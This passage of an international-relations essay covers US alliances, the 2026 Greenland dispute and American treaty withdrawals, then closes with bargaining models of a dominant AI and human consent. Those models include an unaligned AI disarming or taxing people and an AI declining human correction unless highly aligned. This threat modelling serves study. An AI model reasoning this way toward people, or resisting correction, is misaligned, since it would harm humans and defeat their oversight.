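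This answers the question about Europe fairly well, since no West European government was proposing to invade the Soviet bloc. *'We need allies and collective security'*, a paper published by the Australian National University, makes the related argument that a client that commits itself to collective security limits its own freedom to act, which assures its patron that it wants only to defend the status quo. Rhee and Chiang could hardly offer that assurance.

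Cha's account fits Japan less well, since Japan had no army to start a war with and was the obvious centre for an Asian alliance. Its neighbours feared it, but Germany's neighbours feared Germany at least as much, and Hemmer and Katzenstein note that Washington pushed the Europeans much harder to accept their former enemy. Asian governments may also have had their own reasons for not forming such an alliance. Acharya (2005), in a paper also called *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, argues that they developed a norm against collective defence, although several prospective members of SEATO had wanted something like NATO.

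Latin America is a difficult case for both sides. In 1947 the United States signed the Rio Treaty, a multilateral pact under which an attack on one American state counted as an attack on all. Few officials in Washington regarded Latin Americans as equals, and the United States already had considerable control over the region without such a treaty.

Hatch (2022) combines cultural identity and political power to explain the difference between Europe and Asia, and the evidence favours some such mixture. Cha's account is more convincing on Korea and Taiwan, while identity helps most in explaining Japan. If identity did matter, it protected only members of the group, so the United States' good treatment of Belgium offered little reassurance to a Filipino official in 1954.

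### Germany in Europe after 1990

Unification left Germany with about 80 million people and the largest economy in Europe. In the treaty that allowed it, Germany renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and capped its armed forces at 370,000. In 1992 it signed the Maastricht Treaty, which committed it to give up the Deutschmark. Until then, other European countries largely had to follow the interest rates that Germany's central bank set. When the euro began in 1999, the head of that bank had one vote on the European Central Bank's council, the same as the head of Luxembourg's central bank.

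Chancellor Helmut Kohl called German and European unity two sides of the same coin, and he gave up the mark although many Germans wanted to keep it. His decision looks like conviction, but it also looks like the bargain in which a powerful state accepts restraint in exchange for acquiescence, because France wanted monetary union and Germany wanted French support for unification. Historians still disagree about how explicit the exchange was. Germany also got good terms, including a central bank modelled on its own and based in Frankfurt.

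Separating the two explanations would require observing Germany with only the identity or only the institutions, but it has had both since the 1950s. Peter Katzenstein argues in *Tamed Power* (1997) that European institutions had become part of how Germans understood their state. If so, binding Germany to them helped produce the identity, and it may be impossible to separate the explanations cleanly.

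Later disputes suggest that Germany was more restrained on some matters than on others. In 2003 Germany and France ran deficits above the euro's limit, which Germany had insisted on, and persuaded other governments to suspend the penalty procedure. In 2015 the German finance ministry proposed that Greece might leave the euro temporarily if it would not accept its creditors' terms. German leaders were evidently willing to bend a rule or pressure a weaker partner over money, but Greece had no reason to fear that they would use military force.

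### The dispute over Greenland

Ikenberry wrote in 2005 that the advanced democracies lived in a security community where the use or threat of force was "unthinkable". Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 56,000 people, has since been a hard test of that claim. Denmark and the United States are both founding members of NATO.

After returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump called on Denmark to sell Greenland and would not rule out taking it by force, according to WVIA's *U.S. and Denmark reach deal to build U.S. military presence in Greenland* (2026). In January 2026 he threatened a 10 per cent tariff from 1 February on Denmark, Britain, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands, Finland, France and Germany, according to Pattaya Mail's *Trump rules out military action on Greenland, drops tariff threats at Davos*.

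Denmark and Greenland answered that the island was not for sale. The eight countries jointly warned of a "dangerous downward spiral", and President Emmanuel Macron of France raised the possibility of tariffs on American goods, as Outlook India reports in *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish*.

On 21 January, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force. Later that day he dropped the tariffs and announced the framework of a deal. KIOS's *Trump backs off tariff threats and hails 'framework of a future deal'* (2026) quotes him as saying "people thought I would use force, but I don't have to use force". He also told the Danes that if they said no, "we will remember".

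By Deutsch's definition, a security community consists of dependable expectations. In the first half of that remark, Trump acknowledged that people no longer had them, which matters more under this definition than whether he would really have attacked. In the second half he appealed to calculation, saying that force was unnecessary rather than that Americans do not attack Danes.

Other incentives also favored restraint. AsiaOne's *Trump says 'framework of a deal' reached on Greenland* reports that share prices had just had their sharpest fall in three months and that Trump acknowledged investors' discomfort with his threats. He had also made and withdrawn severe threats before, so he may have been bluffing.

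The norm could still have helped restrain the president even if he did not share it. If American officers, legislators and voters found an attack on Denmark repugnant, ordering one would have damaged him politically. He would then have held back out of calculation, because other people had internalised the norm. The public record does not show how much this influenced him.

After months of negotiation, Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed an agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It allows the United States to expand its existing base at Pituffik, open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and propose more. The three governments must then agree on how to carry out the proposal, and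 a dispute goes to deputy ministers after 90 days and then to ministers. That clause does not clearly give Denmark or Greenland a veto.

Trump claimed that the Greenland deal gave the United States "permanent control over security". In GZERO Media's *Trump climbs down on Greenland* (2026), Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, treated it as a reversal for Trump. Both have a point, because the United States did not get ownership but did get more bases and a ban on non-NATO ones. The terms will also still apply if Greenland becomes independent.

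Greenland's parliament approved the deal in early November by 16 votes, with seven abstentions, according to The Standard's *Denmark's parliament ratifies security agreement with US, Greenland*. The Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none. According to CBS News's *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*, the agreement takes effect once Denmark and Greenland notify Washington in a diplomatic note that their parliamentary procedures are complete.

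Denmark's foreign minister said that the deal removed all uncertainty over Greenland but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding, as Bryant (2026) reports in *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*. Soon after the vote, Trump told reporters "we got Greenland", and Danish officials had to repeat that the territory was still part of their kingdom.

The dispute is one of several American reversals since 2016. It is strong evidence against the idea that everyone who could order force within the Western alliance had come to find it unthinkable, but weaker evidence against the claim that shared identity only makes force harder to use.

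### Telling internalised restraint from calculated restraint

When a strong state would lose more than it gained by attacking, it keeps the peace whether its restraint is internalised or calculated. If a neighbour thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the restraint is internalised, seventy years of peace under these conditions should leave that estimate unchanged, because a calculating state would also have kept the peace.

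Now suppose a crisis makes attack attractive enough that a calculating state would attack half the time, while a state with internalised restraint never would. If the strong state holds back, the neighbour's estimate should rise to:

0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

A second crisis of the same kind would raise it to about 0.86. The neighbour learns only from occasions when it was in real danger, and it has to know how tempting those occasions were. Political leaders rarely publish this, and they may not know it themselves until they are tempted.

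An experiment on nuclear weapons shows how changing incentives can expose the calculation behind apparent restraint. Many scholars had argued that Americans observe a taboo against using such weapons. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in "Atomic Aversion" (2013) by asking Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. When the two were equally likely to succeed, a large majority preferred the conventional strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half chose it. Someone who had seen only the first result could easily have mistaken a preference for a taboo. The respondents were members of the public, not presidents, and they might have been more careful if the decision had been real.

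As with the effect of institutions, observers can look for internalised restraint before a crisis by studying how officials reason. If officials have internalised restraint, they should seldom discuss force in private, and when someone does suggest it, colleagues should react with embarrassment or disbelief more often than by estimating casualties. But most of this evidence stays secret for decades, and a government that knows others are looking for it can stage good behaviour.

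Even good evidence about today's officials is subject to the type shift problem, because their successors may differ. A Danish diplomat in 2010 could have interviewed everyone in the State Department and correctly concluded that none of them would consider seizing Greenland.

The 2026 agreement may make the American case harder to interpret. It gives the United States new bases in Greenland and bans its rivals' bases there, so the United States has less to gain by taking the island. If it leaves Greenland alone for the next twenty years, both explanations will fit.

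## American withdrawal from commitments since 2016

Three days after taking office in January 2017, President Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it had signed with eleven other countries but not ratified. In May 2018 he left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. In August 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. His administration said Russia had been violating the treaty, and NATO allies agreed. In November 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory.

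President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on climate change and cancelled Trump's notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2023 he rejoined UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. He did not return to the TPP or Open Skies, and his talks with Iran failed. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump moved to withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement, the WHO and UNESCO again.

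| Commitment | First departure | Return | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | January 2017 | None | Outside; the other eleven have their own agreement |
| Iran nuclear deal | 8 May 2018 | None | Defunct; UN sanctions on Iran resumed in September 2025 |
| UNESCO | 31 December 2018 | July 2023 | Leaves on 31 December 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 2 August 2019 | None | Ended |
| WTO Appellate Body | Unable to hear appeals since 11 December 2019 | None | Still a WTO member, still blocking appointments |
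| Paris Agreement | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 | Outside since 27 January 2026 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 22 November 2020 | None | Outside; Russia left in 2021 |
| WHO | Notice given July 2020 | Notice cancelled January 2021 | Out since 22 January 2026, according to Washington; WHO disputes this |
| UN climate convention | None before 2026 | None | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |
| NATO | None | None | Member |

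On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 more international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 31 that belong to the United Nations and 35 that do not, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. A state cannot formally leave some of these bodies, such as the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which is part of the UN's own staff. The order therefore defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

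The most important entry on the list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, cited in Pulver's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*, says the United States will be the only country outside it. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) cautions that the order's overall practical effect is hard to measure because the administration had already stopped participating in some of these bodies.

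In September 2026, the United States also left the Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026).

### Leaving on notice

Most of these exits followed the agreements' own rules. A state that gives the required notice and leaves has not breached the agreement, though its partners may have made plans that depended on its staying.

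Withdrawal notice periods mattered more in Trump's first term than in his second. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a country can give notice only after the agreement has been in force for three years, and must then wait another year to leave. The earliest possible exit was therefore 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Trump lost, and the United States was out for only 107 days. The WHO's one-year notice period had not run out when Biden took office, so he could cancel that withdrawal.

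By 2025 the three-year wait had long passed. The United States gave its second notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump's inauguration (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025), and the exit took effect exactly a year later. Trump gave notice to leave the climate convention on 27 February 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so that exit will also take effect well before his term ends. A year's notice gives other members little protection from a president who takes office already intending to leave, though it does protect them from one who decides late in his term.

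### Withholding money and judges

The United States can also weaken an institution while remaining a member. It stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, under President Obama, after the agency admitted Palestine. When it rejoined in 2023, it agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears, according to Euronews' Arabic service (2025). In Trump's second term, the country has chosen which parts of the United Nations to pay for (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations*, 2026).

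The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body. WTO members appoint these judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017, and the Biden administration continued to do so. The body has had too few judges to hear an appeal since 11 December 2019. According to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026), the United States blocked the selection of new judges for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026.

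A government that loses a WTO case can now prevent a final ruling by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void, and there have been 25, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had introduced in 2018, and Biden's administration appealed into the void. George W. Bush, by contrast, had dropped his own steel tariffs in 2003, when a final ruling was about to let the Europeans retaliate. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed into the void again in February 2026, on the same day that it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seats.

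This makes it hard to establish whether newer American tariffs break the rules. In July 2026 the United States put extra tariffs on about 23 per cent of what Brazil sells it. Brazil asked for a WTO panel, and on 24 November the United States blocked the request, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). The accused country may do this only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again at the meeting of 17 December. If Brazil wins, the United States can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. The US Supreme Court has been a greater obstacle for Trump than the WTO. In February 2026 it struck down the broad tariffs he had introduced without Congress, and he had to start again under a slower procedure.

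### The unpaid bill at WHO

WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country first met its financial obligations for the current year. The organisation accepted these terms, and no other member has such a right.

The US health department (HHS) declares the withdrawal legally complete in its fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. The United States had not paid its dues, and a State Department official denied that the law made payment a condition of leaving, according to RNZ (2026). WHO's secretariat takes the opposite view. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a committee of member states agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million remained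 unpaid. Losing the vote would matter little to a government that considers itself no longer a member.

The loss of American funding hurt WHO more. In recent years the United States had paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. WHO cut its planned base budget by 21 per cent and, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, eliminated almost 3,000 jobs in the first half of 2025.

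### Casting doubt on NATO

The United States remains in NATO, but President Trump has made its promise to defend its allies less certain. On his way to the alliance's summit in June 2025, he told reporters that his commitment to Article 5, the mutual defense clause, "depends on your definition". The next day he joined the other leaders in reaffirming that commitment.

A simple calculation shows how doubt can matter when the treaty itself has not changed. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing part of a small ally if the United States stayed out, and would lose 20 if it fought. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the United States fights. Attacking pays if:

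10(1 − q) > 20q, or q < 1/3

A fall in q from 0.9 to 0.5 would alarm the ally, but the attacker would still hold back. At 0.3 the attack becomes worthwhile. An ally that can't restore American reliability can still protect itself somewhat by improving its own defences. If it halves the attacker's possible gain, attacking is worthwhile only when q is below 0.2, so the attacker would hold back at 0.3.

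### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question, which courts should leave to the elected branches. Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. William Brennan alone would have ruled for Carter, on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise. Since then presidents have left treaties on their own authority, and no court has stopped them.

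Powell's opinion suggests that a direct clash with Congress might produce a different result. In 2019 Congress required the president to give it 120 days' warning before announcing withdrawal from Open Skies. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, and bars the government from spending money on a withdrawal without that approval. One of its two main sponsors was Senator Marco Rubio, who later, as secretary of state, conducted the review behind the January 2026 withdrawal order. A president who defied the law would create the conflict with Congress that Powell had found missing, but a challenger would still have to persuade a court that they had the right to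 sue.

The 2023 law protects American membership of NATO, but a president could obey it and still bring troops home or send an attacked ally very little help.

These cases also qualify Lisa Martin's claim that legislatures make international commitments more credible. The Senate never approved the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal, and Congress never voted on the TPP, so by her argument those commitments should have been fragile. But the Senate approved the INF Treaty (by 93 votes to 5), Open Skies and the climate convention, and its approval did not keep the United States in any of the three. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith argues that Senate approval may make returning easier, because a later president could rejoin based on the original consent. The United States could then enter and leave the climate convention with each change of party in the White House, as it has with Paris.

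### How unusual the departures are

States rarely leave international organisations. In "Hello, Goodbye" (2019), the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences diverged from those of other members or when other states had already left, and that nationalism was not the main cause.

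The United States had also withdrawn from international organizations before 2016. It left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and returned in 1980. It left UNESCO at the end of 1984, under a Republican president, and stayed out until 2003.

The January 2026 order is harder to fit into this history. Its 66 entries are not directly comparable with the 200 earlier withdrawals, because many are UN offices, funds or loose networks that would not count as intergovernmental organisations. But even if only a third counted, one government would have ordered as many exits in a day as all governments together had typically made in seven years.

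A count of withdrawals also gives leaving the cotton committee the same weight as leaving the climate convention. It omits the blockade of the Appellate Body because the United States never left the WTO, although that blockade may have weakened a rule-based order more than most of the formal exits.

### How other states responded

Allies mostly tried to become less dependent on the United States without breaking with it. In 2014 three NATO members spent at least 2 per cent of their national income on defence; by the alliance's estimate, all members did in 2025. At the summit that June they agreed to aim for 5 per cent by 2035, including 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as roads and cyber defence. Germany changed its constitution so it could borrow more for its armed forces. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have pushed spending up under any American president, so doubts about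 Washington explain only part of the increase.

Governments also looked for other export markets. In January 2026 the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded talks with India that had begun in 2007. Canada set out to double its non-US exports within a decade. Yet when Trump threatened higher tariffs in 2025, the European Union accepted a 15 per cent rate on most of its goods and did not retaliate. It still needed the American market and American weapons for Ukraine, and new trade partners could not quickly replace either.

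Public trust fell faster than official cooperation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as the country posing the greatest threat to Canada, while 55 per cent named it as Canada's most important ally. A European Council on Foreign Relations poll published in January 2026, when the dispute over Greenland came to a head, found that only 16 per cent of people in the EU countries surveyed regarded the United States as an ally.

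In many institutions, the other members carried on without the United States. The eleven remaining TPP countries suspended 22 provisions, most of which the Americans had wanted, and put their own agreement into force at the end of 2018. Britain has since joined. Nearly every country has stayed in the Paris Agreement, including Argentina under Javier Milei, an ally of Trump (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026). But Argentina followed the United States in announcing that it would leave WHO.

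In 2020 a group of WTO members that included the European Union, China and Brazil created a substitute for the Appellate Body by agreeing to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators. The arrangement has 61 members and has settled two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the WTO, points out that governments brought 22 new disputes in two years. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), she calls it a myth that the system is not functioning but concedes that people are right to worry about appeals.

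The United States has not joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, a substitute for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. Members of the arrangement can still get binding rulings against each other in trade disputes, but they cannot get one against the United States unless it lets the ruling stand.

### What survives of Ikenberry's theory

In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, Ikenberry (2018) expected something like this resilience. He separates the order from American hegemony, arguing that it also grew out of centuries of agreement on sovereignty and a much older liberal project. He argues that rising states want more authority within the order rather than its destruction, because its open markets and rules made their growth possible and the WTO gives them a way to contest discrimination. He therefore expects openness, rules and multilateral cooperation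 to last even if American leadership does not.

Ikenberry's 2018 argument that the institutions would survive has held up since then, though some are in worse condition. But it supports a different claim from the one in *After Victory*, which held that weaker states accepted American leadership because institutions restrained the United States. If those states keep the institutions after the United States has stopped accepting restraint, they must find them useful for other reasons. This is closer to Keohane's view that institutions help states cooperate after hegemony.

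In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry tests the original book's arguments against the Iraq War, the rise of China, the debate over whether America is an empire, and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. That description is awkward for his theory, in which lock-in was supposed to reassure weaker states that the leading state would lose too much by turning against the order. Within two decades of the book's publication, he was describing a leading state that had done so.

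Realists argue that the limits never constrained the United States, which kept the agreements that suited it and left when they no longer did, usually after giving the required notice and without much penalty. The pattern of exits gives this some support. The United States has stayed in the International Monetary Fund, where it has a veto over major changes, and on the Security Council, where it also has a veto. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he wanted to expand American leadership in the Fund and the World Bank, which is what we would expect from a government that values institutions for the control they give it, but not from one that rejects institutions as such.

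The simple version does not explain the timing well. The United States was further ahead of other countries in 2000 than in 2017 and could have left with less harm to itself, but it stayed in most of these arrangements. The delays in the Paris and WHO withdrawal rules also allowed an election in 2020 to reverse a president's decision.

On another reading, the limits constrained the United States until they lost domestic support. As early as 2007, Charles Kupchan and Peter Trubowitz argued in "Dead Center" that the coalition of Democrats and Republicans behind American internationalism had collapsed, partly because the Soviet threat had gone and the parties had moved apart. This reading explains the timing of the breaks and why some outlasted Trump's first term. Both main candidates opposed the TPP in 2016, and no president of either party has restored the Appellate Body.

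The wider public may not have given up on these commitments, since majorities have continued to support NATO in polls. The change in who became president mattered most, because a president could withdraw from treaties without anyone else's agreement.

This reading fits the record best, but it reassures weaker states less than Ikenberry's theory did. Belgium can keep every promise it made in 1949 and still be unable to influence an American primary election. It can watch Americans argue over their commitments, as foreign governments did when 18 members of the House of Representatives travelled to the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026 to press for renewed cooperation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Such a visit is evidence that a later government might return to the Paris Agreement. A country deciding whether to build a power station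 that will run for forty years also needs to know whether the government after that would stay, and the visit is no evidence of that.

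## Whether a far more capable AI would need human consent

Belgians could not vote in American elections, but in the 1940s their government had things that the United States wanted and could not easily take by force. This gave the United States a reason to restrain itself. Whether a dominant AI would have a similar reason depends on what people could refuse it and how long their refusal would matter.

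### What people could refuse

At first, people could refuse a great deal, because they mine the metals, run the chip factories, repair the power lines and drive the lorries. If enough of them stopped working, an AI running in data centres would soon stop too.

Two developments could end this dependence. AI might learn to do all the work people do, and robots might take over the whole supply chain for computing, including its power supply. Mohseni expects something like this but allows that new kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case AI could go on needing people indefinitely.

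Legitimacy is also useful to a ruler because people who accept a government's authority obey it without constant policing. An AI that governed through human officials and soldiers would benefit from this much more than one that acted through its own machines.

People with nothing to sell could still resist. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that they would fight back. Levin thinks it unlikely that an AI's industrial growth would kill them as a side effect while they stood by, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance is therefore risky leverage, because a threat of sabotage gives an AI reason to disarm people first as well as reason to offer them good terms.

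### A model of the bargain

Mohseni treats all humans as one party and all AI systems as another, and has them divide one unit of resources. The model has five main quantities:

- x is the share that humans get. The AI keeps 1 − x.
- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, or the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. At 0 it would produce nothing alone, and at 1 it would lose nothing.
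- γ (gamma) is the damage humans could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, or how much it achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- α (alpha) is its alignment, from 0 (it gives human welfare no weight) to 1 (it cares about nothing else).

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. If AI technology raises s to 10, humans can reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources, because 10 × 0.1 is also 1.

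The AI's goal output is κ(1 − x) as long as humans get enough to keep their labour and institutions going. If they get less, its output falls to θ times that amount. Its payoff is a weighted average:

(1 − α) × goal output + α × human welfare

### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

The welfare of 0.632 is the pre-AI baseline. The disagreement point is what each side would get if bargaining failed, and for humans it can be much lower than that baseline. Once a powerful AI exists, they can't return to a world without it. If talks broke down, they might lose a war, or the AI might outbid them for land and energy. In bargaining theory, each side will accept any deal that beats its disagreement point, even one that leaves it worse off than before the AI existed.

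Suppose the AI needs no human help, so θ is 1. In a conflict, humans could destroy 5 per cent of its output but would lose half of their pre-AI welfare, which puts their disagreement point at 0.316. They could reach the same welfare without a conflict if they had 3.8 per cent of the resources, and the AI would give up as much as 5 per cent to avoid one. Both sides would therefore prefer any share between these figures to a conflict, but even 5 per cent gives humans a welfare of only 0.393, compared with about 0.63 before the AI. Similarly, Country C in the trade bloc example willingly joined a bloc that left it with 8 units instead of 10.

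This can happen even if the AI needs people. Suppose θ is 0 and people need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, will give them only that 5 per cent. Human welfare is again 0.393, so being indispensable protects people only if they also have enough bargaining power.

### How much leverage is enough

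An AI with an alignment of 0 will pay people no more than their cooperation is worth to it. Let h be the share humans need to match their pre-AI welfare, which is 0.1 in this example. If conflict would cost the AI nothing, and if people need no more than h to keep working, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only when:

θ < 1 − h

If the AI gives up a tenth of the resources (h = 0.1), it gains only if θ is below 0.9. When θ is 0.8, human help accounts for a fifth of the AI's output, so the AI still gains, but when θ is 0.95, human help accounts for only a twentieth and the AI loses.

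Capability does not appear in this condition because it increases what the AI can produce with people and what it can produce without them by the same proportion. Capability still matters indirectly, since Mohseni assumes that more capable systems will also be more independent.

The power to do damage can make up for lost dependence. The AI will then accept a deal that keeps humans above their baseline if:

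h < 1 − θ + γ

At full independence, γ alone must exceed 0.1. But this leverage also shrinks unless people's power to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output. If they could always destroy 2 units, that would be a fifth of the output of an AI with a κ of 10, but only a fiftieth when κ is 100. The threat would stop being sufficient once κ reached 20. Mohseni does not count a peace that rests on threats alone as mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

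Competition between AIs for human help would increase the share of resources humans could get in return, but only up to 1 − θ. If θ were 0.95, humans would get at most 5 per cent.

If an AI can get the same input from several similar groups of people, they will compete by accepting less, until each gets only what it would have without a deal (its disagreement point). Portugal mattered to Washington after 1945 largely because nobody else could offer the Azores.

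In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls everything the AI depends on. With s at 10 and κ at 100, this elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because the example gives the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority had the elite's figures for both, it would also need no alignment at a θ of 0.5.

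Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Without any alignment, a deal that would leave both sides better off was possible in 62.3 per cent of them, but the sides reached one in only 36.8 per cent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and do not estimate the chance of a good outcome.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

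When the AI needs no help and fears no damage, everything it leaves to people is a loss to its own goal. It will keep them at their pre-AI welfare only if it cares about them enough. For humans whose baseline is 0.632, whatever the bargaining procedure, its alignment must be at least:

κh/(κh + 0.632)

Here κh is the goal output the AI gives up, and 0.632 is the human welfare it gets in return. An AI that could dictate terms would need somewhat more alignment than this, because it would stop giving once the next unit was worth more to its own goal. The table sets h at 0.1.

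| Capability (κ) | Least alignment needed under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI can dictate terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. If we counted the AI's output in tens instead of ones, a κ of 100 would become 10, and the same AI would need an alignment of 0.61 instead of 0.94. Nobody could measure a real system as 94 per cent aligned.

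For any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that the AI's goals are insatiable. By "insatiable", Mohseni means that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans. The alignment also has to last across many variants, because developers copy and modify their systems. Mohseni thinks this would take reliable monitoring.

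Whether AI goals would be insatiable is an open question. If the AI's use for resources levels off, the alignment it needs levels off too. The alignment it needs also levels off if AI makes people more productive as fast as it gains capability. For example, an AI that could dictate terms would need an alignment of 0.73 whether s and κ are both 10 or both 100.

Mohseni also computed the alignment needed from a highly independent AI with strong bargaining power, facing humans who would lose heavily in a conflict. The median was 0.984 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.511 when it did not. The case for some alignment is therefore much stronger than the case for near-perfect alignment.

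Even an AI that was easy to satisfy might not let people correct it, because a correction could change its goal. Suppose people put a weight of 0.2 on being able to correct the AI and 0.8 on consumption, and the AI is fully achieving its goal. If full human control would lead to a correction one time in ten, an AI that could dictate terms would accept that control only if its alignment were at least 0.33. If control would lead to a correction eight times in ten, its alignment would have to be at least 0.8. The more likely oversight is to correct the AI, the more the AI must care about the people overseeing it to accept that oversight.

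### Why a predatory AI might hold back

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he imagines an AI that wants zinc, which people own, and compares its gains from buying the zinc with its gains from stealing it. He then takes away people's protections one at a time.

An AI that wants zinc will buy it rather than steal it if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. An AI that wants to keep that production in its own territory will then take only part of what people make.

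If people have nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason to leave them something, since people who have lost everything produce less next year. The economist Mancur Olson described a secure dictator in the same way, as someone with an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later period, and T what it gets in every period by taxing people moderately. With δ again the value today of a unit received one period from now, taxing pays if:

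δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI taxes when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. That is plausible for a secure AI, but one that expects its developer to replace it soon might care very little about later periods.

An AI of this kind might even limit its own power, which is the closest Thompson's theory comes to Ikenberry's bargain. Some rulers restricted their own right to take property so that their subjects would invest more. The AI would gain from a similar limit only if people believed it would keep to it. Suppose people produce 12 units when they expect the AI to take half, so it gets 6. If they trusted a cap of 40 per cent and produced 18 units, it would get 7.2.

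In Thompson's last case, the AI has a single chance to take anything. People respond by producing only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI would get 5 from trade and 3 from ignoring people, it pays for zinc in advance as long as a unit received one period later is worth at least 0.6 of a unit today. People then get the full benefit of trade, which is better for them than being taxed. But this case assumes the AI can't force anyone to work, which is a generous assumption about something so powerful.

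Thompson concludes that the worst outcome needs three failures at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

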